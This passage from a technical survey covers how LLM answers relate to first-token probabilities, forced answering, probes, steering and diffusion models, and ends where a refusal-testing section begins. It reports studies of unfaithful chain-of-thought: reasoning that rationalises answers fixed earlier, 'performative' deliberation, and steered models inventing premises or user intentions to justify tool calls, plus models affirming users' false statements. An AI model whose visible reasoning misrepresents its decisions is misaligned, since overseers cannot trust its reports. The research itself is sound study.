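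A prompt that forces the model to answer with a letter can also remove a refusal, but only by changing what the model does. When a model openly corrects itself, any reader can see that the answer has changed. When a response contradicts itself without resolving the contradiction, it has no single finished answer. The response about Venus figurines that Molfese and colleagues collected is an example.

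### When the first token is not an answer

Adding up the probabilities of all valid answers can reveal a formatting conflict. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, calculated the chance that a model would reply with only a valid whole number. With numbers up to 30, this chance ranged from 21% to nearly 100% for the combinations of instruction-tuned model and prompt kept for the main analysis. Among combinations below the study's 10% threshold, it fell as low as 0.2%. Prefilling the opening of the reply does not always solve the problem, since the chance for Mistral 7B Instruct was below 0.01% even with a prefilled opening.

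Guo and colleagues traced one such failure, in which Qwen3 models answered a quoted question before making the requested forecast, to one line of the prompt: the quoted question's instruction to answer with a letter. In one case, the complete output was "A" followed by "50" on the next line, and the scorer missed the forecast because it was on the second line. When they deleted the instruction, the share of prompts on which a letter was the most probable first token fell from at least 95% to zero in all three models.

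Starting the forecast sentence for the model also worked, raising the typical combined probability of the five permitted numbers from below 50% to above 50% in all nine models tested. For the three Qwen3 models, the chance that a reader who was right had received a higher forecast than one who was wrong rose from 49% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%. Measured by squared error, the repaired forecasts were still slightly worse than always forecasting 50%.

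Probabilities read at the wrong position can still be informative. Guo and colleagues improved lm-polygraph's faulty confidence score without changing the position, by comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False" instead of using the probability of "True" alone. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a correct answer then received a higher score than a wrong one 86% of the time, about the same as when they read the probabilities at a suitable position. The same kind of rescaling did not help the forecasts, so an evaluator has to test each case.

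### Both readings from one response

*TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026) treats the gap between a model's written answer and its first-token probabilities as a formatting failure. The benchmark has 38,279 five-option questions from Chinese licensing exams in traditional Chinese medicine. The researchers tested 29 instruction-tuned models with 0.27 to 14.8 billion parameters. Each model wrote one response of at most 16 tokens per question, using greedy decoding. The software collected every letter from A to E in the text as the written answer, and separately recorded the most probable letter at the first token. A model that knows the answer but ignores the requested format would be marked wrong on its text but right on its probabilities.

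Accuracy on the written answers ranged from 18.95% for Gemma 3 270M to 77.98% for Qwen2.5 14B. Huang and colleagues don't report first-token accuracy or how often the two readings differed, so the formatting interpretation is an assumption of the design, not a finding. They have released the models' outputs for each question, so others should be able to check that assumption.

The design also makes other kinds of conflict hard to see, because sixteen tokens leave no room for reasoning and little for a correction. If a model wrote "B, no, A", the software would record both A and B and, on a question with one right option, mark the answer wrong.

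Some conflicts in this benchmark occur even when the model follows the format, because 2,386 questions have several right options, 3.5 on average, and the first-token reading can give only one. Qwen2.5 14B wrote exactly the right set of letters on 54.99% of these questions, or about 1,310. The two readings must differ on all 1,310, which alone gives a mismatch rate of 3.4% across the benchmark.

A model may not have a settled answer even when the two readings agree. In *MORABLES*, the two readings were equivalent, yet the best models contradicted their own choices in about 20% of cases when asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question. A new prompt may therefore remove a mismatch by changing the answer, not just its format.

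### What the opening word reveals

Responses often begin with a word such as "First" or "Let". *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* tested how much that word affects the result. For each mathematics problem, the researchers found the 20 most probable opening tokens, forced the model to start with one of them and let it continue normally. Some of the results for instruction-tuned models:

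| Model and problems | Probability of top opener | Accuracy with top opener | Accuracy with 20th opener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, GSM8K | 99.5% | 96.66% | 96.63% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, GSM8K | 97.4% | 96.39% | 90.13% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, GSM8K | 77.3% | 92.48% | 90.25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, BigMath | 60.6% | 31.04% | 25.38% |

Gemma's twentieth most likely opener had a probability of about three in ten million, yet accuracy barely changed when Gemma started with it. Each problem has one right answer, so the two openers must have led to the same answer on at least 93% of problems (96.66 + 96.63 − 100). Gemma's 99.5% therefore measures how predictable the opening word is, not confidence in an answer.

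Accuracy changed more in some cases than in others. The 6.3-point drop for Qwen3.6 was the largest among the nine combinations of model and problem set, and Qwen2.5 7B lost nearly a fifth of its correct answers on BigMath. In the base version of Gemma 4 31B, accuracy fell from 70.01% with the top opener to 55.30% with the twentieth.

An opener that does not name an answer can still make a correct one more likely. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that starting with "Okay" or "Alright" made some reasoning models write longer responses, check their work more and score higher on mathematics tests.

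The experiments show that an evaluator should not read an answer into openers like "First" or "Let", which don't state a verdict. They don't test whether a model that opens with "No" will go on to defend that answer. Zhang and colleagues studied responses that open with a verdict, and found that wrong verdicts led to further errors.

Longer openings can have a stronger effect. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) took the first 15% of each of a model's earlier attempts and had the model continue it eight times. Models struggled to recover from poor beginnings, even when the researchers added "wait" or "however". *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need* (2025) found that the early tokens of right and wrong solutions were about equally good starting points, and that most errors came later. Both findings can hold if some bad beginnings are hard to recover from but most wrong solutions don't start with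 one.

### Recovering from an error in the same response

If a model can correct an error it has already written, its opening does not fully determine the rest of its answer. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested seven models for this ability. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem. Llama 3.1 405B then inserted an error, such as a misplaced decimal point or a wrong operation, and the original model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it.

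In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for overtime, and she works 45 hours. The altered text used 1.5 times the rate, which would give her $475. Llama 3.3 70B, continuing from that text, pointed out that the problem gave 1.2 and changed the overtime rate from $15 to $12, which leads to the right total of $460.

The table shows percentage accuracy with and without an inserted error. MATH-500 contains competition problems, which are harder than the school problems in GSM8K.

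| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, error | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| QwQ 32B | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

The small models rarely recovered, while DeepSeek-R1 nearly always did. Llama and Qwen, which are not reasoning models, recovered often enough to show that a model can correct itself without special training for it. Recovery also depended on the style of the text. On GSM8K problems where the opening contained an error, QwQ's accuracy fell from 66.4% to 24.0% when a different model had written the opening.

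The test may overstate how well models correct their own mistakes. Silver and colleagues note that another model's errors may be unusually easy to notice, and Eliza's overtime rate contradicted a number in the question. A false claim that a city has a certain flight, or that a number has a certain factor, is harder to detect. The scores also don't distinguish corrections the model stated openly from cases where it silently used the right number later.

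*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often miss errors in their own text that they can correct when the same errors come from someone else. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across the models tested. Forcing the model to write a correction marker reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models were therefore often able to correct the error but did not start to. In *Well Begun, Half Done*, a marker did not fix answers that began badly, perhaps because a model can fix one wrong number more easily than a wrong approach.

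Some products may build corrections into their responses. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for smartwatches and smart glasses in which a tiny model on the device writes the first four to eight words and a large model continues. The large model had to correct the opening in at most 3.7% to 8.4% of queries, depending on the set-up. Because the tiny model writes the opening words, they are not evidence of what the large model would answer.

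Cheng and colleagues also tried three ways of correcting a bad opening: a sentence marked "Correction:", a natural change of direction, and a joke. Their 15 test users strongly preferred the last two. If developers follow that preference, evaluators may find it harder to tell a correction from a contradiction.

### Contradictions that remain in the response

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, counted contradictions in 25 models that can answer with or without thinking. Their benchmark, PatternEval, has 2,415 prompts with pictures. A response counts as contradictory if it makes incompatible claims about the same thing and does not resolve them. Another model, Seed-2.0-Pro, judged only the text that a user would see. Some of the results:

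| Model | Contradictions, no thinking | Contradictions, thinking | Leaked reasoning, no thinking | Leaked reasoning, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 26.87% | 34.49% | 32.22% | 13.50% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.13% | 1.45% | 25.22% | 8.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.18% | 0.44% | 18.93% | 1.93% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.54% | 0.27% | 47.39% | 0.13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.75% | 0.14% | 0.29% | 0.00% |

"Leaked reasoning" means drafts, self-corrections and other working in the visible answer. This includes open corrections, but the benchmark does not count them separately. The rates suggest that thinking moves most of this material out of the reply. For Kimi K2.6, the share of replies with leaked reasoning fell from nearly half to about one in 800.

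The average contradiction rate was 2.74%, but nearly half of that came from Qwen3.5 0.8B, a very small model. Without it, the average is about 1.6%. GPT-5.5's rates correspond to about 18 contradictory responses without thinking and three with it.

These figures are not estimates for ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that tend to provoke failures, which raises the rates. They also did not count a contradiction separately if it was part of leaked reasoning, which lowers the rates. In a calibration set with human labels, only about 54% of the contradictions the judge reported were real.

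A response can also affirm and dispute the same statement without strictly contradicting itself. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.5, requests for study materials or research papers that contained a false statement. In 29.4% of responses, the model both affirmed the statement and disputed it, usually affirming it first. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 60.1%. Some of these responses only praised the statement or called it partly true, so not all of them are unresolved contradictions.

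The researchers then showed responses to 300 people and asked them to rate the false statements. English speakers called the statement inaccurate in only 46.7% of ratings after reading an explicit refutation with no affirmation, and in 28.7% after an indirect objection. The responses to such requests averaged about 47 lines, with the objection in only two or three. An extractor that reads every line may therefore record that the model rejected the claim, even though many readers do not take that answer from the response.

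### Which tasks make the opening matter

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), a study of fact-checking, compared models' accuracy when they gave the verdict before the justification and after it, and found little difference. Qwen3 8B was right 89.5% of the time when it gave the verdict first and 88.0% when it gave the justification first. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 69.7% and 72.5%. The researchers think the questions were easy enough for the models to decide without extended reasoning. Answers to individual questions could still have changed even though overall accuracy was similar.

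Order had a larger effect on opinions. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked three models about affordable housing in 90 matched sets of prompts, and compared their answers with those they gave when asked only for a choice. This was the agreement:

| Model | Choice, then explanation | Explanation, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi | 79.4% | 70.3% |
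| Gemma | 98.6% | 64.7% |

When Gemma explained first, its answer differed from its direct choice in about a third of cases. Both formats ask for a stated choice, so a preamble is unlikely to explain the difference. These choices have no correct answer, so the result doesn't show whether the changed answers were better.

The order of reasoning and answering also changed answers when models had to pick the true statement about a picture. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* reports that answering first changed 64 of 500 predictions for a 3B model, correcting 44 errors and introducing 14. In a version built on another 8B model, 3.2% of the responses that reasoned first ran out of tokens before giving an answer. A scorer would mark those responses wrong, although the model had not changed its answer.

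Even a neutral opener can affect whether a model disagrees with a user. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, starting the response with "Wait a minute" made models dispute false statements more often. Some models disputed them as often as when the researchers asked directly whether the statement was true, but some also disputed more true statements.

The strongest evidence that an answer constrains later text comes from answers in earlier turns of a conversation. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) planted answers in conversations about videos. Final accuracy ranged from 5.9% to 46.0% after a wrong answer and from 59.1% to 92.7% after a correct one. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) found that showing a model its first answer again protected correct answers against bad advice but also blocked the correction of wrong ones. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that earlier answers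 influenced later ones in all 22 models tested, even when no one asked for consistency. These experiments don't measure what happens within one response, but they test actual answers rather than words such as "First".

The opening of an answer therefore seems to matter least when it is a neutral word before a worked solution, or when the question is easy. It matters more when the model gives a verdict before doing a calculation it needs, answers a question of opinion, or has to contradict the user. Strong reasoning models recover from many visible errors, so results from older chat models may overstate the effect for current ones.

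### An experiment that would separate the four kinds

No one appears to have published a breakdown of these conflicts for current models. Producing one would require open models, such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, because the evaluator needs their token probabilities. Each model would write one complete response per question, with greedy decoding and a generous length limit. The evaluator would then compare the probabilities at the first visible token, after any thinking block, with the finished answer.

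The questions should include knowledge tests, problems that take several steps, opinions and requests that models may refuse. Every conflict would then get one label, which splits the mismatch rate into parts:

mismatch rate = (F + T + R + C + U) / N

N is the number of questions. F and T count conflicts in which the first token was not an answer. A conflict counts towards F if the prefilling test points to formatting, and towards T if it points to a changed answer. R counts refusals, C counts open corrections, and U counts unresolved contradictions. A response can begin with "Sure" and correct itself later, so labellers should check for R, C and U before using F or T.

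Existing tools can do part of the labelling. The extractor in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) returns the model's final committed answer, or "ABSTAIN" if it declined. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses a judge to decide whether a model maintained, retracted or corrected an earlier claim. People would still need to check the contradictions, because the judge in *Beyond Correctness* was often wrong about them.

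Suppose 120 of 1,000 questions produce a conflict, with F = 70, T = 25, R = 15, C = 8 and U = 2. Formatting would then account for 58% of the conflicts, and fixing it would reduce the mismatch rate from 12% to 5%. The choice of reading would matter only for the remaining 50 questions. An evaluator who wanted to study contradictions would need a much larger test. At GPT-5.5's rate of 0.75% without thinking, finding 100 contradictions would take about 13,000 questions.

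## When the answer is settled during a chain of thought

Suppose a model thinks for 1,000 tokens about the glucose question and then answers A. If it would also have answered A after 100 tokens, the other 900 did not change the outcome. Experiments like those of Turpin, Chen, Arcuschin and their colleagues can't detect this, because they examine finished reasoning, not the answers the model would have given along the way. Researchers get those earlier answers by interrupting the model.

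### Forced answering

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tests. For each question the model wrote a chain of thought, usually three to six sentences long, and then answered. The researchers interrupted each chain as follows:

1. Cut the chain after a given sentence, or remove it entirely.
2. Ask for the single most likely answer, and write the start of the model's reply for it.
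3. Compare the probabilities of the option letters at the next position.
4. Check whether the most probable letter matches the answer given after the complete chain.

Forced answering is therefore a first-token reading with prefilling, repeated at different points in the reasoning. It measures P(o | x, r₁ … rᵢ, f), where r₁ … rᵢ are the first i sentences of the reasoning and f is the inserted phrase.

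On three sets of school science questions, the chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. The accuracy gained from reasoning is a poor guide to how much the answers depend on the chain. Reasoning raised accuracy on LogiQA by only one percentage point, but LogiQA answers depended on the chain more than answers to any other test except AQuA.

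The researchers also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. After a planted sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model worked out 6%, which was not one of the answer options, and chose 4.67%. In this case, the written reasoning affected the answer.

### Answer trajectories

Reasoning models write far longer chains, so their answers have more chances to change. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied forced answering to Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. After each sentence of thinking, they inserted the token that closes the thinking block, followed by the opening words of an answer.

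The resulting list of answers, A₀, A₁, … Aₙ, is the answer trajectory. A₀ is the answer with no reasoning, and Aₙ is the answer after all n sentences. The last-switch index marks the final change:

t* = the largest i for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁, or −1 if the answer never changes

Here is an invented trajectory for a chain of five sentences:

| Sentences of reasoning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
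| Forced answer | C | C | B | C | D | D |
| Smoothed answer (k = 2) | C | C | C | C | C | D |

The answer switches from C to B, back to C, and then to D. The last switch is between A₃ and A₄, so t* is 3. Only the tokens in the fifth sentence come after the model has reached its final answer.

The move to B lasts for a single sentence and may be noise. To remove such flips, Datta and colleagues accept a new answer only after it has appeared k times in a row, and keep the previous answer until then. With k = 2, the example has one switch instead of three, but the smoothed trajectory reaches D one sentence late. With k = 3, it would show C throughout even though the model answered D, so smoothing can hide a real change near the end.

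For Qwen3-4B, they report that the answer changed on 32% of queries, and that the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. The average conceals large differences between tasks:

| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Answer never changed | Never changed, smoothed | Average switches | Average switches, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 67.0% | 3.59 | 0.61 |
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 19.4% | 23.5% | 7.15 | 1.64 |
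| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 63.0% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% | 98.8% | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The choice of tool was almost always the same with and without reasoning, but four out of five mathematics answers changed at least once, so "decide early" is a fair description of tool choice but a poor one of mathematics.

Both headline figures also seem to depend on smoothing. Without it, the answer changed on about 37% of all queries, and an average of about 550 tokens followed the last change across the four tasks. The token counts appear to leave out queries on which the answer never changed. If so, the smoothed figure of 856 tokens for choosing a tool comes from only about a dozen queries.

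The pattern was similar on harder tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, where 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after the model last switched answers. Datta and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), to predict when the answer had stopped changing. Stopping the reasoning at that point saved about 500 tokens per query and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

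### A single decisive sentence

A trajectory records which answer is most likely, but not how likely it is. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) also interrupted models after each sentence, and recorded the probability of the most likely answer at that point. They call the sentence with the largest increase in this probability the commitment boundary. If the probabilities after four successive sentences are 20%, 24%, 90% and 93%, the boundary is the third sentence.

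The increase was usually abrupt. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the second largest. Where this jump occurred depended mostly on the model. Gemma 4 26B often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%. Before that point, a model often had no confident answer, or had one that it later dropped. On competition mathematics, GPT-OSS chains with a dropped answer were more than twice as long as those without.

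To test whether the text after the boundary mattered, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS's solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics contest. Each selected number went up or down by one to five. The table shows how often the final answer stayed the same:

| Numbers changed | Up to the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

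The comparison is uneven. When the researchers altered the early part, they also removed everything after it, so the model could not use the later text to recover. They left the early part intact when they altered the later part. Even so, changing half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so the answers depended partly on that text.

Scalena and colleagues kept only chains for questions that the model got wrong without reasoning, and on which reasoning raised its confidence in the right answer by at least 50 percentage points. This selection ensured that the reasoning up to the boundary was necessary. They call only the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect on the result. They acknowledge that the phrase they inserted to force an answer may also have made the model commit earlier than it would have on its own.

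### Easy questions and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its reasoning: a probe, forced answering, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read only the text. Gemini had to name the answer the reasoning pointed to, or reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet indicate one. If the probe can predict the answer long before Gemini can, the model has information about its answer that its reasoning does not yet show. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

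The tests used DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Redux and on GPQA-Diamond, the harder part of GPQA. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start, while Gemini reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on.

The researchers compared how fast each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A difference near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the probe or forced answering picked it up.

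| Model and test | Probe against text reader | Forced answer against text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is sharp for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS, the gap on hard questions was still about half of what it was on easy ones.

Two MMLU questions illustrate the difference. One asks what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer more than 90% confidence before any reasoning, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The other asks what a line of code prints in Python 3. At first the probe's top prediction was the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38 the model noted a difference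 between the two versions, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction changed.

On MMLU, reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2.0% of DeepSeek-R1's steps in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the others. But they did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction, so a single "wait" is weak evidence that the answer has just changed.

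"Performative" may be too strong a word for some of this reasoning. If a model goes through four options in order, as people are taught to do in exams, a text reader has no answer to report until the end, but the model isn't necessarily pretending to be uncertain.

Boppana and colleagues stress the effect of a question's difficulty on when the answer is settled, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more. Their choice of questions may explain part of this difference. Scalena and colleagues dropped every question that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those questions probably account for much of the early settlement on MMLU.

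### Measuring commitment without a probe

A probe is a separate classifier, and it may pick up information that the model itself does not use. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid this by working from the model's own probabilities. At every token before a yes/no verdict, they take the sequence-likelihood score S of each possible ending and subtract:

δ = S(yes) − S(no)

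Counting only these two endings, the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^−δ). If δ is 2, that is 88%. They then define three quantities:

- **Answer onset:** the first token at which software can identify the verdict in the text.
- **Commitment time:** the earliest token before onset at which the eventual verdict is ahead by at least 2, provided that it stays ahead until onset.
- **Lead:** onset minus commitment time.

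If the model commits to a verdict at token 26 and the verdict appears at token 43, the lead is 17 tokens. The theory is called a finite-answer theory because it covers only a fixed set of answers, each with specified wordings.

Under greedy decoding, letting the model continue from each point would not show whether its preference had been stable, because the model would write the same text as before and reach the same verdict either way.

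Zhang and colleagues asked a 4B Qwen3 model whether the sum of four numbers was even, or whether one sum was larger than another. The model had to put its verdict at the end of a short response with a fixed layout. On average, it committed to the verdict 17 to 31 tokens before writing it. The model was right on only 84% of the comparison questions, and it committed in advance to wrong verdicts as well as right ones. The measure of commitment therefore predicts the model's verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct. The lead was shorter in a version of the layout designed to make the verdict easier for software to identify.

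### Changing the decision from inside

If a probe finds a decision that really guides the response, then altering the corresponding activations should alter the answer. Researchers do this by steering. They average the activations for responses that end in "yes", subtract the average for those that end in "no", and add a multiple of the difference v while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, and α sets the strength and direction of the push.

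Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on questions with two possible answers. They trained probes on activations from the last token before the reasoning. They report each probe's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random "yes" case higher than a random "no" case, with 0.5 being the result of guessing.

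The AUC was 0.99 or higher in every model on two of the tasks, spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour. The probes predicted the answer least well on logical deduction, where the model had to work it out. The AUC on that task was 0.69 to 0.88, and reasoning improved accuracy the most, raising Gemma 2 9B's from 65% to 90%.

Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than equally strong steering in random directions. Cox and colleagues examined the reasoning behind the answers that had become wrong. In some cases the model invented a false premise. For example, when asked whether a sentence about Lionel Messi was plausible, a steered model described Messi as a basketball player and reasoned from that to the altered answer. In other cases the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow. Strong steering also produced incoherent reasoning.

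Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied actions instead of answers. The model had to decide whether to make a tool call, which is a request to outside software such as a weather service. In two small reasoning models, probes predicted this decision before the first reasoning token with an AUC above 0.9. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases. In the other cases, the reasoning may have changed the decision.

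They report that steering changed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. At the strongest settings, with thinking on, the rates were:

| Model and test | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool controlled the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play the song. When steered, it reasoned that the user must want the volume tool, and set the volume to 100.

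Two other language models classified how the reasoning had changed. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, their classifications agreed in 58 cases where steering had added a tool call. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user intentions to support the call. The classifications also agreed in 27 cases where steering had prevented a call, and in 18 of these the main change was more hesitation. The finding that reasoning justifies an altered decision therefore holds mainly for added calls.

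In both studies the steering continued while the model wrote its reasoning and its answer, so it could have acted on the decision at the start, on each step of the reasoning, or directly on the final words. Thinking also made Qwen3-4B easier to steer. The strongest steering added tool calls in 62% of When2Call cases with thinking on, compared with 29% with thinking off. If the decision was already fixed and the reasoning had no effect on it, thinking should not have made this difference, although a longer response also gives the steering more tokens to act on.

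The results may not carry over to every reasoning model. Cox and colleagues had some success predicting one such model's answers in advance, but little success changing them. Esakkiraja and colleagues found many decisions that steering did not change, particularly in GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call.

### What a probe may be picking up

A model often mentions several candidate answers in its reasoning before it settles on one. Just before it writes "B", its activations must contain the information needed to write "B", whether or not B will be the final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a probe may succeed by detecting the word the model is about to write.

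To distinguish the candidate the model would name next from its final answer, they trained two probes on the same positions, one to predict each. In synthetic puzzles with several named candidates, they used the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probes identified the next candidate 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing, and the final answer 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

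A different set-up gave the opposite result. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with thinking on, using MMLU questions and a probe that could draw on all of the reasoning so far. They again used positions where the next option named was not the final answer. The table shows how far each probe's accuracy exceeded its baseline, in percentage points:

| Model and task | Next candidate named | Final answer |
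|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, puzzles | 73.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, puzzles | 62.3 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 23.0 | 62.8 |

On MMLU, the probe predicted the model's final answer well above baseline even before the reasoning had mentioned any option, so it was not just detecting the next word. When the final answer was wrong, the probe usually predicted that wrong answer rather than the correct one.

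The two set-ups differed in model, task, positions and probe, so it is not clear which difference reversed the result. Han and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the task, but some of their probes failed to train. Task difficulty is a plausible explanation. Without reasoning, Llama did no better than chance on the puzzles, so there was probably no early answer to find, whereas on MMLU, models often have the answer before they start reasoning.

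In a further, exploratory test, the activations from just before one candidate's name were inserted just before another's. The model then named the inserted candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the insertion. A model's next word can therefore be easy to read from its activations and easy to change, yet have little effect on its final answer.

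### From a readable answer to a settled one

A probe or a forced answer can predict the final answer early without showing that the model could no longer change it. Cox and colleagues tested whether answers could still change by editing the reasoning. When they replaced it with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with a misleading argument, more than half of the answers on anachronisms changed in every model, even though those answers had been almost perfectly predictable before the reasoning began.

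Forced answering also measures what a model would answer if it had to stop, which may not be the answer it would reach by continuing. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues measured where continuing leads in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). At each token of a GPT-3.5 response, they tried the likely alternatives and let the model finish many times from each one. They then weighted the results for each alternative by its probability, as in the earlier sum over beginnings, to get the chance of each final answer at that token.

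On one question about an actress, most continuations that started before the 34th token ended with the right name, Robin Tunney. Almost all of those that started after it ended with Mia Sara, which was wrong. In other responses, the turning point was a punctuation mark or a choice between "that" and "who". The method takes far more computation than forced answering because it requires generating many complete responses for every token. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and reasoning models may be better at recovering from an unlucky word.

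An unchanged answer is also weak grounds for concluding that the reasoning was useless. A check that finds no error leaves the answer as it was, and nobody knows beforehand which checks will find one. On the mathematics problems that Datta and colleagues used, stopping early enough to save 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by about 4%, so some of the later reasoning corrected mistakes. Scalena and colleagues add that the text after the boundary may serve other purposes, such as preparing for a follow-up question.

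### Models that can fix the answer before the reasoning

All of these experiments used models that write from left to right, so they write the reasoning before the answer. Diffusion language models instead start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over many steps, in any order. The answer at the bottom of a response can become permanent while most of the reasoning above it is still blank.

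Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, recorded when each token became permanent. They call a response answer-first if its answer became permanent before the median token of the reasoning displayed above it. When LLaDA-8B solved competition mathematics problems with 512 positions to fill, 73.9% of its responses were answer-first. The answer typically became permanent 23% of the way through generation.

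Forcing LLaDA-8B to fill in positions roughly from left to right raised its accuracy on these problems by about eight percentage points. With twice as many positions, the model wrote little of its reasoning after the answer, and forcing this order made almost no difference. Another diffusion model, Dream-7B, rarely wrote much of its reasoning after the answer, however many positions it had.

Asking LLaDA-8B to think step by step on school word problems raised the share of answer-first responses from 15.9% to 24.5% and lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 74.3%. With the left-to-right restriction, the same request barely changed accuracy.

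To test whether the timing of the answer itself mattered, Yeom and colleagues turned word problems into four-option questions with a reserved position for the answer letter. They kept that position blank for the first half of the process. For comparison, they did the same to a reasoning token that the model would have fixed at about the same time. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
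|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 90.6 |
| Dream-7B | 55.3 | 55.8 | 69.7 |

Delaying the answer helped all three models more than delaying the reasoning token. The reserved position made the models settle on their answers much earlier than they do in ordinary responses, so the gains may be smaller in normal use. An early answer is not necessarily a guess, since the model processes the whole question at every step.

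With these models, a token's position in the text doesn't show when the model chose it. Reasoning that becomes permanent after the answer is an after-the-fact explanation, even though the user reads it first. An evaluator can detect this only from a record of the order in which the model filled the positions.

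## Refusals: what the first words say and what the rest delivers

A response that begins "I can't help with that" may go on to help, and one that begins "Sure" may end up declining. In a refusal test, the first answer is this opening phrase, and the finished answer is what the full response provides. Evaluators use these tests to check whether a model withholds harmful content and whether it answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. Both results depend on how much of the response the evaluator reads.

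### Three ways to score a refusal test

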